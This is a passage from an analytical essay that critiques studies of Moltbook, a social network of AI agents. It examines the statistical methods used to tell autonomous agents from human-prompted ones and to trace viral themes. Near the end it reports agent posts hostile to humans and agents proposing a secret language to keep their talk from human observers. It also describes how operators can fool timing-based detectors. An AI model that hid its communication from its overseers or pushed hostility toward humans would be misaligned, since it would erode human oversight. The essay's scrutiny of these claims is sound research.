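On both Moltbook and Reddit, most posts receive little attention and a few attract enormous discussions. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found heavy tails in comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community. Brach and colleagues found that a few accounts write most of the posts, which they describe as a human pattern "reproduced entirely by AI agents".

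The fact that a few posts receive most of a platform's comments does not show that agents wrote them. Suppose each new comment goes to a post with a probability proportional to the comments it already has. A few early leaders will collect most of the comments whether people, language models or simple scripts write them. A feed that puts popular posts at the top can have this effect by itself. Human and agent activity would both very probably produce this heavy-tailed distribution, so finding it hardly changes the odds between the two.

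Details of the distribution can differ more than its general shape. For comments per post, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia estimate an exponent of 2.22, compared with 1.7–1.9 in earlier research on Reddit. At 2.22, a discussion with 1,000 comments is about 166 times as rare as one with 100, compared with about 63 times at 1.8. They add that a lognormal curve fits the full eight months better, so the exponent is only a rough summary.

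The researchers found a clearer contrast in votes. A discussion ten times as large has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. This difference held when they allowed for downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post. However, we can't infer from it who acts on Moltbook, because the sites also differ in their feeds and in the instructions that participants receive.

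De Marzo, Marin and Garcia accept that they cannot fully verify the agents' autonomy. They consider sustained human control of individual interactions implausible because there are so many interactions. Like Scott Alexander's argument from speed, this argument does not rule out scripts.

### Why a tiny P value can accompany a negligible effect

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. It depends on sample size as well as effect size. Suppose 50.0% of posts in one group and 50.3% in another contain a question. With 1,000 posts in each group, the P value is about 0.9. With a million in each, it is about 0.00002. The difference is 0.3 percentage points in both cases, and few readers would care about a difference that small.

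Li reports that accounts he classed as human-influenced wrote more varied posts than those he classed as autonomous (P < 0.001). The averages were 0.991 and 0.982 on a scale where 1 is the most varied. He rightly adds that the difference is small and that both groups scored extremely high. A headline saying that humans make agents "significantly more diverse" would be misleading, because the difference is significant only in the statistical sense.

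He also found that promotional posts increased from 20.1% before the February shutdown to 28.0% after it, with a P value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His measure of effect size, Cramér's V, is 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring it shows that the period accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in whether a post was promotional. Whether an effect is negligible depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Knowing the date would hardly help anyone guess whether a particular post was an advertisement, but an increase of about eight percentage points could mean a lot of extra work for a moderator who has to remove advertisements.

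A small correlation can be misleading too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.063 between a post's length and its upvotes. With 1.3 million posts, the P value would be practically zero, but length explains only 0.4% of the variation in votes. They conclude that what agents write does not affect the votes they receive. That goes too far, because this kind of correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and votes on Moltbook are very uneven. Over half of posts have none, and one has 7,858. Length matters a great deal by another measure in the same paper, with 84.8% of posts of at least 500 words attracting engagement, compared with 16.6% of those with ten words or fewer.

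Standard P values also assume that observations are independent. Many posts share an author or an operator, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of posts, and the correct P value can be far larger than the published one.

Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the average distance in subject matter between communities on Moltbook and on Reddit. The 628 Moltbook communities form 196,878 pairs, and treating each pair as a separate observation would have made the result look much too certain. Instead, they drew 628 communities at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average distance between them. They did the same for 230 Reddit communities and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The average distance was 0.048 greater on Reddit, and the middle 95% of the repeated results ran from 0.019 to 0.072. The difference is therefore probably real, but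 fairly small compared with the average distances of 0.662 on Reddit and 0.615 on Moltbook.

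## Using posting times to tell agents from humans

Moltbook publishes the time of every post but not who or what wrote it. Li tried to infer authorship from the posting times. He reasoned that an agent waking on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they think of it, so uneven intervals would suggest human involvement.

### Measuring how regular an account is

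His measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Four gaps of four hours have a CoV of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is 5.2 hours, so their CoV is 1.3. Dividing by the mean removes the effect of how often an account posts, so one that posts every ten minutes can have the same CoV as one that posts every ten hours.

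Li used only posts, because agents may comment at any moment in reply to others. He dropped gaps of less than one second between posts, treating them as duplicate submissions, and left out accounts with fewer than five posts. He called accounts autonomous if the coefficient of variation of their gaps was below 0.5, and human-influenced if it was above 1.0.

| CoV | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
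|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% count as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. But 82% of all accounts in the collection had posted too seldom to classify, so the human-influenced accounts make up just under a tenth of the total. The excluded accounts may well behave differently. For example, if someone installs an agent and loses interest after it introduces itself, its account will never reach the five posts needed for classification.

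The cutoffs come from the usual statistical interpretation of spread, not from accounts whose operators were known. Posts that arrive at completely random moments have a CoV of 1 in the long run, so an agent that reacts to unpredictable events will end up close to the upper cutoff, and which side it falls on will depend on chance.

### Why the shares changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li put 26.5% of accounts in the autonomous group, 36.8% in the human-influenced group and 36.7% between the two. He revised the paper five days later and attributed the new figures to leaving out comment times and extending the data from ten days to fourteen. The longer period gave accounts that had looked regular more time to show irregular gaps.

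These reasons don't explain the change well. The methods section of the first version already describes gaps between posts and doesn't mention comments. Li estimates that the longer period lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points but that newly arrived accounts raised it by 4.6, so together they explain almost none of the 11.2-point fall.

He also raised the minimum from three posts to five, which he doesn't list among his reasons. Three posts give only two gaps, and two gaps are often similar by chance. If an account posts at random times, two gaps have a 35–50% chance of producing a CoV below 0.5, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation the researcher uses. With four gaps, the chance is 13–20%. Many accounts in the first version's autonomous group may therefore have qualified by chance. Analyzing the new data with the old minimum would show how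 much the change mattered.

The two versions also differ on whether other evidence supports the timing method. In the first, the share of agents owned by X accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular, and signs of human influence in the text roughly doubled. Li wrote that if timing were only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles." In the revision, he found no significant relationship with either. He now describes the signals as independent and therefore informative, but by his earlier standard the new result counts against the method. The result isn't decisive, because the revision used simpler keyword checks of the content, which could have missed a real link. The main evidence he has left to validate the method is the February shutdown.

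### What a heartbeat does to the gaps

Agents that nobody prompts post evenly only if they post nearly every time they wake. Moltbook's instructions let an agent check the feed and leave without posting. Suppose an agent wakes at a fixed interval T and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². Multiplying by T gives the gaps a mean of T/p and a standard deviation of T√(1 − p)/p, so:

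CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent's CoV is below 0.5 only if it posts more than 75% of the times it wakes. An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the times has a CoV of 0.95. Neither would count as autonomous, even if no human had intervened since installation.

Many agents run on personal computers, which people switch off. If an agent posts hourly from a computer that is off for eight hours a night, each day has fifteen gaps of one hour and one gap of nine. The mean gap is 1.5 hours and the standard deviation is 1.94 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.29. This happens to be the average for all the accounts Li measured. The same nightly shutdown has a larger effect on agents that post more often, and one posting every half-hour would have a CoV of 1.86.

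The reverse error is just as easy to produce. A script that publishes human-written text every four hours has a CoV of 0.

| Account | Who composes the text | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script posting human-written text every four hours | A person | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent posting on 80% of its wakings | The model | 0.45 | Autonomous |
| Agent posting on half of its wakings | The model | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
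| Agent posting hourly, computer off eight hours a night | The model | 1.29 | Human-influenced |

Regular posting times are easy to fake, because ordinary operating systems include a scheduler that can be set to post every four hours with one line of code. Li argues that such timing is hard to fake because keeping to four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort, but that is true only of someone posting by hand. He concedes that "sophisticated operators" could schedule their prompts, but doing so takes little skill.

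Changes to the site also disrupted the timing of agents that kept to their schedules. He assumed a heartbeat of four hours or more, but Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes during the period he studied. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every half-hour for the next five would have a CoV of 1.24. The February outage could have had a similar effect. Ten days of posts exactly four hours apart, interrupted by one 44-hour gap, have a CoV of 1.09, and he doesn't mention removing that gap.

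A researcher could get more from the same timestamps by checking whether the gaps are multiples of a common interval. Gaps of 4, 12, 8 and 20 hours have a CoV of 0.54, which looks ambiguous, but all four are multiples of four hours. A person posting by hand would be very unlikely to produce that pattern over dozens of posts. Posts that break the pattern are worth checking separately because somebody may have prompted them, although a mention by another agent can also trigger a post. The test works best over short periods because the timer may reset whenever the computer restarts.

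### Bursts and the opposite conclusion

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure but drew almost the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their data collection, 99 had a CoV well above 0.7, their cutoff for irregular activity. They concluded that software was running the accounts, because 26.1% of the 545,833 gaps between actions lasted less than a second. The busiest account had 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

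They counted comments as well as posts, which explains part of the disagreement. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every 30 minutes and sends k items in quick succession. Each cycle has k − 1 gaps close to zero and one of nearly 30 minutes, so the CoV is about √(k − 1). If the agent sends one post and ten comments each time it wakes, the CoV is 0 for its posts alone but 3.2 for all its activity, even though its schedule is perfectly regular.

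Bursts of posts cause the same problem for Li. An agent that woke every four hours and wrote three posts a minute apart would have a CoV of 1.4, so Li would call it human-influenced. He also discards gaps under a second, which are the hardest for a person to produce.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the gaps did not fit a Poisson process, in which each action happens at random and independently of the last. They attribute this to software working through batches. But they pooled the gaps from all 100 accounts, and a mixture of fast and slow accounts would not fit even if each account acted at random. The poor fit is therefore weaker evidence than the sub-second gaps.

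The further conclusion that such timing is inconsistent with agents that "read, think, and then post" does not follow, because software can prepare several replies one after another and send them together. The gap between two comments then measures how quickly the software sent them, not how long the model took to read or compose.

The speed of first comments also suggests that software was watching the feed. The median wait was 16 seconds in the data Zhang and colleagues used, 34 seconds in Brach and colleagues' data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Those figures cover only posts that received a comment, and a few scripts could have written most of the first comments.

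Posting rates need more caution. Brach and colleagues report that 14,122 of 34,905 authors exceeded ten posts an hour, but most authors wrote fewer than ten posts in the whole period. The rates were probably calculated over very short spans, so that two posts five minutes apart would count as 24 an hour. Short spans were common. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was only 2.48 minutes.

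### Automated and autonomous posts

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "automated" and "autonomous" as the same thing. A post is automated if software published it without a person acting at that moment. It is autonomous, in the sense that matters for most claims about Moltbook, if the model decided the content that the claim is about. A post is automated but not autonomous when a script publishes text that a person wrote. The reverse is true when an owner tells an agent to post without saying what to write, because a person triggers the post but the model chooses its content.

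Posting times are evidence of whether an account is automated. For example, Li found an account named FiverrClawOfficial that wrote 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart, and another, ClaudeOpenBot, that wrote 8,337 in about ten hours. Scripts almost certainly sent these comments, but the timing doesn't show whether a person wrote the message, prompted a model to write it, or let the model choose the subject.

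An agent can have a perfectly regular heartbeat whether its persona file is detailed or almost empty. The heartbeat therefore can't show how well the agent fits 10a Labs' description of Moltbook's agents as more like "a programmable persona" than independent actors.

### Writing speed

In *Autoreflection* (August 2026), Lewis tried to rule out human typing by measuring how fast accounts appeared to write. Lewis divided the number of characters in each post or comment by the time since the account's previous one. The data came from a public dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days, with times recorded to fractions of a second.

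An account called Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Typing it in that time would take about 1,400 characters a second, and a fast typist manages about ten. Eudaemon_0, the account that campaigned for encrypted messages, published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. That is over 800,000 characters a second, far too fast even for a language model. At least one of the texts must have been ready before the gap began, so the calculation rules out typing during the gap but doesn't show who wrote the text beforehand.

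Lewis deals with this objection by looking at replies. On 31 January, three agents commented on a post by an account called void_watcher. About three minutes later, void_watcher answered all three within 1.1 seconds. Each reply addressed the comment above it, so nobody could have written the replies the day before.

A person would still have had about three and a half minutes from the earliest comment to the last reply. A script can release text that someone has just typed, so it is better to divide the total length of the replies by those three and a half minutes than by the 1.1 seconds. If the replies were long, typing them in that time would be implausible. Even then, a person could have pasted the comments into a chatbot, told it what position to take and used a script to post the results. The replies are therefore good evidence that a model wrote them but weak evidence that nobody directed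 it.

Lewis goes further and says the three accounts studied in detail have machine signatures that "rule out human puppeteering". The signatures make it implausible that a person typed those accounts' comments by hand, but they don't rule out a persona file that assigned the subject or an owner who asked for particular posts. Eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, which no person would do by hand, but its owner could still have dictated any of its 310 posts.

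The timing evidence therefore applies more to individual items than to whole accounts. Lewis accepts that timing doesn't prove that Dominus's early post about consciousness was automated or that void_watcher's long essays were machine-written. The posts that attract attention are often long and isolated, which makes them the hardest to test this way.

Dominus also shows how two timing methods can give different results for the same account. Li traces Moltbook's talk of consciousness to a 28 January post about "error correction", and he treats its author as human-influenced because the account posted irregularly. That post appears to be "Error Correction is Everywhere", by Dominus, which was sending long comments less than half a second apart on the same night. If the posts are the same, the gaps between the account's posts suggest human influence, while the gaps between its comments suggest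 automation. Both could be true, since an owner can prompt an agent that also comments by itself, and neither result shows who thought of error correction.

### Hours of the day

Software can post around the clock but people have to sleep, so some researchers have looked for signs of human involvement in how posting varies over the day. Gautam and colleagues found that each hour of the day contained between 3.45% and 5.34% of posts, compared with 4.17% if posts were spread evenly. They take this nearly flat curve as a sign of automation. Zhang and colleagues used the first nine days of data from the same Observatory and found clear peaks during North American and European business hours. They conclude that people run most agents interactively instead of leaving them to work in the background. Brach and colleagues repeat that conclusion but cite Zhang and colleagues for it, so it isn't independent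 evidence.

One curve contains posts from 78 days, and the other contains posts and comments from nine days, though its comments come from only about four of them. On one of those four days, 5 February, four accounts flooded the site with comments, so a few scripts running for part of a day could have created the peak.

The flatter curve could be misleading too, because the Observatory's polling loses most posts during bursts, which could have made the peaks look lower. The timing of the peaks doesn't match either. Gautam and colleagues found a mild rise between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which in winter is midnight to 9 a.m. in New York. That fits working hours in Europe and much of Asia better than those in North America.

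Price and colleagues found a much stronger rhythm, with 54.8% of posts in the six busiest hours of the day, compared with 25% for an even spread. Li flagged the same percentage of accounts, but this is a coincidence. Price and colleagues collected only 20,040 posts, while others saved more than ten times as many from the same period, and they warn that their sample may favour accounts that were active while their program was running.

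Even a complete and accurate curve would not show how many posts people had prompted. Suppose people prompt every post, but only during an eight-hour working day. If equal numbers of them live in three regions whose time zones are eight hours apart, the curve will be flat. Now suppose nobody prompts any post, but every agent runs on a laptop in Europe that is open only from nine to five. The curve will peak sharply during European business hours. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the mild rise in their own curve similarly comes from the hours when operators start their agents.

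The curve does show that at least 17.2% of posts followed some daily rhythm. The quietest hour had 3.45% of posts, so an evenly spread background can account for at most 24 × 3.45%, or 82.8%. The remaining 17.2% includes posts that people prompted and posts that agents made by themselves on computers that were switched on only during the day.

Posting times for individual accounts are more informative than platform-wide totals. If an account posts at every hour of the day and night for a week, no single person is typing each post as it goes up. But a team could be, or one person could have written the posts earlier and scheduled them.

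### From flagged accounts to human-run accounts

News readers may take the 54.8% to mean that people ran 54.8% of the accounts. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of human-run accounts that the method flags, and specificity is the share of all other accounts that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true share of human-run accounts is h, the flagged share is:

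flagged = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives:

h = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, h is (0.548 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.148 / 0.4, or 37%. The table also shows the probability that a flagged account is human-run.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of accounts that are human-run | Chance that a flagged account is human-run |
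|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 37% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% | 20% |

The same 54.8% could therefore mean that people run nearly all of these accounts or about an eighth of them. Specificity could be low, because an agent can exceed the cutoff just by running on a computer that its owner switches off at night. If half the agents that nobody prompts exceeded it this way, specificity would be about 0.5. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the method flags human-run and other accounts at the same rate, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate h.

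Nobody has measured either rate, because doing so would require accounts whose origin is known for certain. A researcher would also have to define "human-run" first, for example as an account whose operator chose the subject of most posts. The result would apply only to the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts.

### What bot detection on human platforms teaches

Researchers have spent over a decade looking for automated accounts on sites made for people. Li notes that they found differences between these accounts and human ones in timing, language and connections to other accounts. He adds that their methods can't be applied directly to Moltbook, because they were designed to separate humans from bots. Most accounts on Moltbook may be bots, and the dispute is over who directs them.

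On a human platform, posts that arrive on the hour, day and night, are strong evidence of software, because people rarely keep such a schedule by hand. Li's method reverses this by treating irregular posts as evidence of a person. But software can post irregularly too. Lewis lists several ordinary causes, including mentions by other agents, retries after hitting a rate limit, a laptop shutting down and an owner running out of credit with the model's provider. Lewis concludes that regular timing can be conclusive, while irregular timing is only evidence. However, regular timing can only settle whether the posting is automated, not who wrote the posts.

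Bot detectors produce false positives even when they make the stronger inference, from regular posting times to automation. A newspaper that schedules its headlines will post with machine-like regularity although journalists wrote every word. When bots are rare, these false positives can outnumber the bots correctly flagged. Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the people. It will flag 450 bots and 475 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts will belong to people.

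As with coordinated accounts, a second signal helps only if one innocent cause would not produce both. A sleeping laptop, for example, affects both the gaps between an account's posts and the hours of the day when it posts. An account's timing, its owner's profile and the wording of its posts are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, so it matters that they no longer agreed in Li's revised analysis.

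Operators also change their behaviour, sometimes in response to detection. After 5 February, the four busiest commenters nearly stopped, and new high-volume accounts appeared with different rhythms. Li compares this to the contest between bot operators and detectors on human sites, and recommends looking for unusual patterns instead of one interval. A published cutoff is especially easy to evade. An operator can post dictated text every four hours to make it look autonomous, or add random delays to make an agent look human.

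## What the February shutdown shows about viral themes

After the database exposure, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that a researcher can use as if they had arranged it. He had already sorted accounts by how regularly they posted. The reset affected all of them at once, so if the irregular accounts depend more on people, they should return at a different time from the regular ones.

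Agents whose operators prompt them often would probably return sooner after the shutdown, because an agent with an old key can't post until somebody gives it the new one. An operator who prompts an agent several times a day will notice the problem within hours, while one who installed an agent and forgot about it may never notice. Li reports that 87.7% of accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall (P < 10⁻¹¹⁷).

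Even if these figures are right, they are only evidence of how soon operators noticed. They don't establish who wrote the posts, because an attentive operator can enter the new key and then let the agent decide what to post.

### Figures that do not agree

Li gives two incompatible explanations of what happened. In one passage, regular agents came back late because they needed "their operators to notice the outage and re-authenticate". In another, they "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. Whichever group had returned first, the result would have seemed to confirm one of these explanations.

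Li uses the claim that regular agents resumed first to explain a different result, which comes from measuring regularity separately within windows of a few days. Accounts he classed as autonomous made up 9.2% of those active from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. The 47.9% is compatible with the 87.7% if a few irregular accounts returned within six hours and many regular ones followed over the next three days. But then the regular agents came back last, which contradicts his explanation.

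The "overall" share of 36.9% is also out of date. The rest of the paper's 12 February version gives the share of irregular accounts as 54.8%, and 36.9% is almost the same as the 36.8% in Li's 7 February version. Both versions report a chi-square of 551.76 even though the classification changed between them, so Li seems to have carried the result over without recalculating it. The 87.7% is probably out of date too, so comparing it with 54.8% would not fix the problem.

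Li acknowledges in a note that he worked under "extreme time pressure" and relied extensively on AI tools, and that errors may remain.

### When the site was down

Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but his methods section dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is 67 hours and 50 minutes. His introduction says the site went offline on 1 February. If the shutdown began at 17:35 that day, it lasted 43 hours and 50 minutes, so the methods section may have the wrong date. However, Li also used the 31 January time to decide which posts came before the shutdown.

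Neither start date fits the other evidence. Li's own data include 101 comments that the four busiest commenters made on 2 February, when the site should have been closed whichever start date is right. *MoltNet* (2026) lists four data collections with material from 2 February, three of which also have material from 1 and 3 February. The list gives dates but not times, so it doesn't rule out a closure of several hours.

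Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found a gap in the Observatory Archive's comments that could be mistaken for a shutdown. The archive has no comments from 10:37 UTC on 31 January to 04:20 UTC on 2 February, but it has 38,166 posts from the same 41.7 hours. That is about 22,000 posts a day, close to the site's average in its first days. Comments then continue without another long break until the data end on 4 February, although according to Li, the site was closed for the first 33 hours after they resumed.

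Eziz thinks the archive probably failed to save comments during the gap, but notes that without independent records of when the site was running, nobody can rule out that agents wrote almost none. Either way, the posts show that Moltbook was not closed for the whole gap. It did go offline for a time, as Wiz reported, but a closure of 44 hours or more is very unlikely. Moltbook's server logs could show when the site was down and when each agent received a new key.

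### The missing comparison

If the site was already running on 2 February, Li's "first six hours" were an ordinary stretch of Tuesday 3 February. They ran from 8:25 a.m. to 2:25 p.m. in New York and from early afternoon to evening in Berlin, when many operators would have been awake and prompting their agents. Li doesn't report the irregular share for the same hours on another day, so we can't tell whether 87.7% was unusual.

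The share would probably have been high on any day that late in the period. An account that posted five times on 29 January and then stopped had little time to develop irregular gaps, and it could not appear in a sample from 3 February. Accounts still posting by then had been through more interruptions, so they would look more irregular than accounts as a whole even if no shutdown had occurred.

A real shutdown would have made the comparison partly circular. A single 44-hour gap can raise a perfectly regular agent's CoV above 1.0, so the shutdown would have made agents that returned look human-influenced. A perfectly regular agent that never returned would still have a CoV of 0.

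A better test would classify accounts using only their posts from before the reset, then measure how long each took to post again. The researcher would repeat the measurement from the same hour on an earlier day without a reset. If irregular accounts returned sooner only after the reset, that would be good evidence that their operators paid closer attention.

### Tracing six themes

Li also used the shutdown to investigate where six viral themes came from. For each theme, he searched posts and comments for keywords, found the earliest match and looked up how regularly its author posted. He then compared the theme's share of content before 17:35 on 31 January with its share after 13:25 on 3 February.

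| Theme | First match (UTC) | First poster's timing | Share before and after | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crypto | 29 January, 00:42 | Very irregular | Not given | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Very irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
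| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Ambiguous (CoV 0.881) | 0.43% to 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not given | Too few posts | 17.2% to 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Platform-suggested |
| Secret language | Not given | Too few posts | 0.75% to 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Hostility to humans counts as human-seeded only because of the rule about falls of more than half, which Li added after the 7 February version. The rule doesn't apply to themes that match a topic Moltbook suggested, such as "my human".

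### Why the first match may not be the origin

A keyword search matches words regardless of what a post means. Li's keywords for hostility include "humans are" and "obsolete", which would match "humans are asleep" and a complaint about obsolete software. His list for consciousness includes "awareness" and "existence", so a post about security awareness could be counted as one about consciousness.

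Li's first consciousness match was the post about error correction, which covered quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Lewis identifies a clearer example, posted 69 minutes later, in which Dominus asked whether it was "experiencing something" or just executing instructions. Dominus's post was the seventh on the site, so Li's match was one of the first six. If each post had a 10.2% chance of matching, there was a 48% chance of at least one match among six posts (1 − 0.898⁶). Because the subject was so common, someone was likely to raise it early.

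The post's sophistication is weak evidence that a human wrote it. Li argues that such a post was "unlikely to emerge from an untrained system", but agents use models trained on a great deal of writing about physics, brains and AI, and those models can easily connect the three.

Being first also doesn't mean an account influenced the others. To show that a theme spread from one post, a researcher would need to find later posts that replied to it, linked to it or copied its distinctive wording. Agents that never saw the post could have raised the same subject, especially if they used the same model.

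Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but he could classify the first poster for only four themes. His autonomous group held 15.3% of accounts, so four accounts chosen at random would include none of them 51% of the time (0.847⁴). Chance could easily have produced his result, even if the timing method worked perfectly.

### Why a theme's share can fall

Li takes a large fall in a theme's share of posts after the restart as a sign that the theme had depended on people. But the share also falls when the number of other posts grows. If 43 of 10,000 posts are hostile to humans, their share is 0.43%. If 43 of the next period's 60,000 posts are hostile, the share drops to 0.07%, even though agents and people wrote the same number of hostile posts.

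Something similar seems to have happened to the consciousness theme. The 7 February version of the paper reports 9,955 matches, 84.6% of them posts, or about 8,420 of 91,792 posts. The 12 February version has about 13,050 of 226,938. If the additional posts date from 6 to 10 February, accounts published about 940 matching posts a day up to 5 February and about 930 a day afterwards. The theme's share of new posts fell from 9.2% to 3.4% because the number of other posts grew sharply.

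Dilution probably doesn't explain the whole fall in hostility, which was almost three times as large as the fall in the consciousness theme. But the Network Contagion Research Institute counted about 47,000 posts in the site's first three days, and 0.43% of that is only about 200. One or two busy accounts could have written them all and then stopped.

The falls also grew as Li added later days of data. Hostility had fallen 3.05-fold in the 7 February version and 7.22-fold in the next, while the fall in uses of "my human" grew from 2.47-fold to 3.93-fold. Talk of a secret language had risen slightly in the earlier version but fell in the later one. If people had stopped posting because they needed new keys, these themes should have recovered as operators restored their agents. A decline that continued for a week suggests that the site's content changed gradually.

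Li attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, not to operators seeding a theme. Yet it fell more than the consciousness, Crustafarianism and crypto themes, which he attributes to people. A large fall therefore doesn't distinguish human-seeded themes from others. Li says the shutdown may have temporarily disrupted Moltbook's automated suggestions, but he gives no evidence of this.

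Li's argument about the themes also conflicts with his main result. If accounts that depended on people returned first, their themes should have been especially common just after the restart. Li instead writes that content depending on human effort disappeared when operators had to restore access. Yet he explains the rise in promotional posts after the restart by arguing that operators with commercial interests returned fastest, so he treats both a rise and a fall as evidence of human involvement.

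Other things changed in the same week. News interest was fading, so someone who had asked for a manifesto to attract reporters had less reason to ask for another. Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat interval on 5 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute a surge in comments between 4 and 6 February, which peaked at 2.2 million in a day, to changes in the instruction files. Agents that visit more often can change the mix of subjects even if no operator does anything. Comparing the days just before and after the reset would reduce these problems, but Li's "after" period runs to 10 February.

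### How Crustafarianism began

The only detailed account by someone directly involved comes from rk, who operated the founding agent. In an X post quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, rk said they gave the agent access to Moltbook and found that it had invented the religion, created a website, written theology and begun to preach. By morning the religion had 64 prophets, and other agents were adding verses to its scripture. In Astral Codex Ten's report, rk called the process "self organizing".

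If this is accurate, nobody dictated the announcement, although rk could have suggested a religion beforehand. The founding post appeared at 20:40 UTC, which was 12:40 p.m. in San Francisco, 9:40 p.m. in Berlin and after 2 a.m. in Delhi. A reporter could ask where rk was at the time. If rk was in California, the claim that the agent founded the religion while its operator slept would need explaining, but the prophets could still have joined overnight.

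On 30 January, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if rk was telling the truth, real individual agents must have been responsible. By 2 February he suspected human help, because Crustafarianism had lasted longer than most of the religions on the site and he doubted that agents could sustain such a project. This is a reason to check whether an operator was involved, but it isn't evidence of any particular instruction.

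Either a person or a model could have come up with the 63 vacant prophet seats, which Li took as a sign of human composition. According to Alexander, the church had 64 prophets, a familiar number in computing, and its founder, an agent called Memeothy, was the first, which left 63 seats.

The religion may not have had a single founder. The radio station WJR (2026) credited an agent called RenBot with generating the "Book of Molt", which set out the religion's basic beliefs and rituals. This is compatible with the other account, since Memeothy could have announced the church and RenBot could have written one of its texts. Tracing the religion's origin still requires finding out which agent wrote what, and when. The agents' names alone can't establish this, because the security hole described in 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* may already have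 been open on 29 January.

The religion's later growth was partly scripted. Operators can install ClawHub's *Church of Molt* skill, which includes a program that an agent runs to join. New members must submit a verse to the church's Great Book, so an agent that adds scripture may just be following the steps to join. The skill also describes a "Claw Dance" that members often share with their operators. It isn't clear when the skill appeared, so it may not explain how the first prophets joined.

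It therefore remains unclear whether a person invented Crustafarianism. The founder's irregular posting and the fall in the religion's share are only weak evidence that someone did, and rk's word is not enough to rule it out. Besides the agent's model log, there may be useful records of how the website was made, such as the files' creation times, the commands that published them and the account that paid for the web address. These could show how much of the work the agent did.

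### The other five themes

The evidence of human involvement is strongest for crypto, though little of it comes from the shutdown. People can profit when a coin becomes popular, and the Shellraiser account received an implausible number of votes while a coin of the same name was on sale. Alexander also found an account called DonaldTrump that seemed to promote a coin in comments on hundreds of posts. This is good evidence that people drove much of the promotion, but Li's keywords would also match an agent that mentioned crypto because it worked on a trading site.

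The measured fall in crypto may be wrong. Li searched for terms such as "$CLAW" and "token launch", which could miss automated commands for creating tokens. If those commands increased in the days he added, crypto could have grown as a topic while his keyword measure fell.

The evidence suggests that "my human" came from Moltbook's staff, who used similar wording in the instruction file. The staff are humans who influenced the whole site, but that doesn't mean operators asked for the posts.

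People clearly directed some of the posts that were hostile to humans, including the plan to overthrow humanity that an X user told a bot to publish. Nobody has established what share they directed, so the origin of the theme remains undecided.

The origin of the talk about a secret language is also unclear. Platformer reported that after one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a language for private communication. Operators selling messaging apps had a motive to encourage posts about privacy, but an encrypted app is different from a new language. Li could not classify the first account to mention such a language.

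The source of the posts about consciousness is undecided for a different reason, which is that two explanations are plausible. Operators could have asked for such posts to attract attention, or Claude could have written them unprompted, since it tends to discuss consciousness with other copies of itself. The steady count of about 930 matching posts a day fits either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to run agents with known instructions and see how often they bring up consciousness without being asked.

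## Finding the cause of a behaviour

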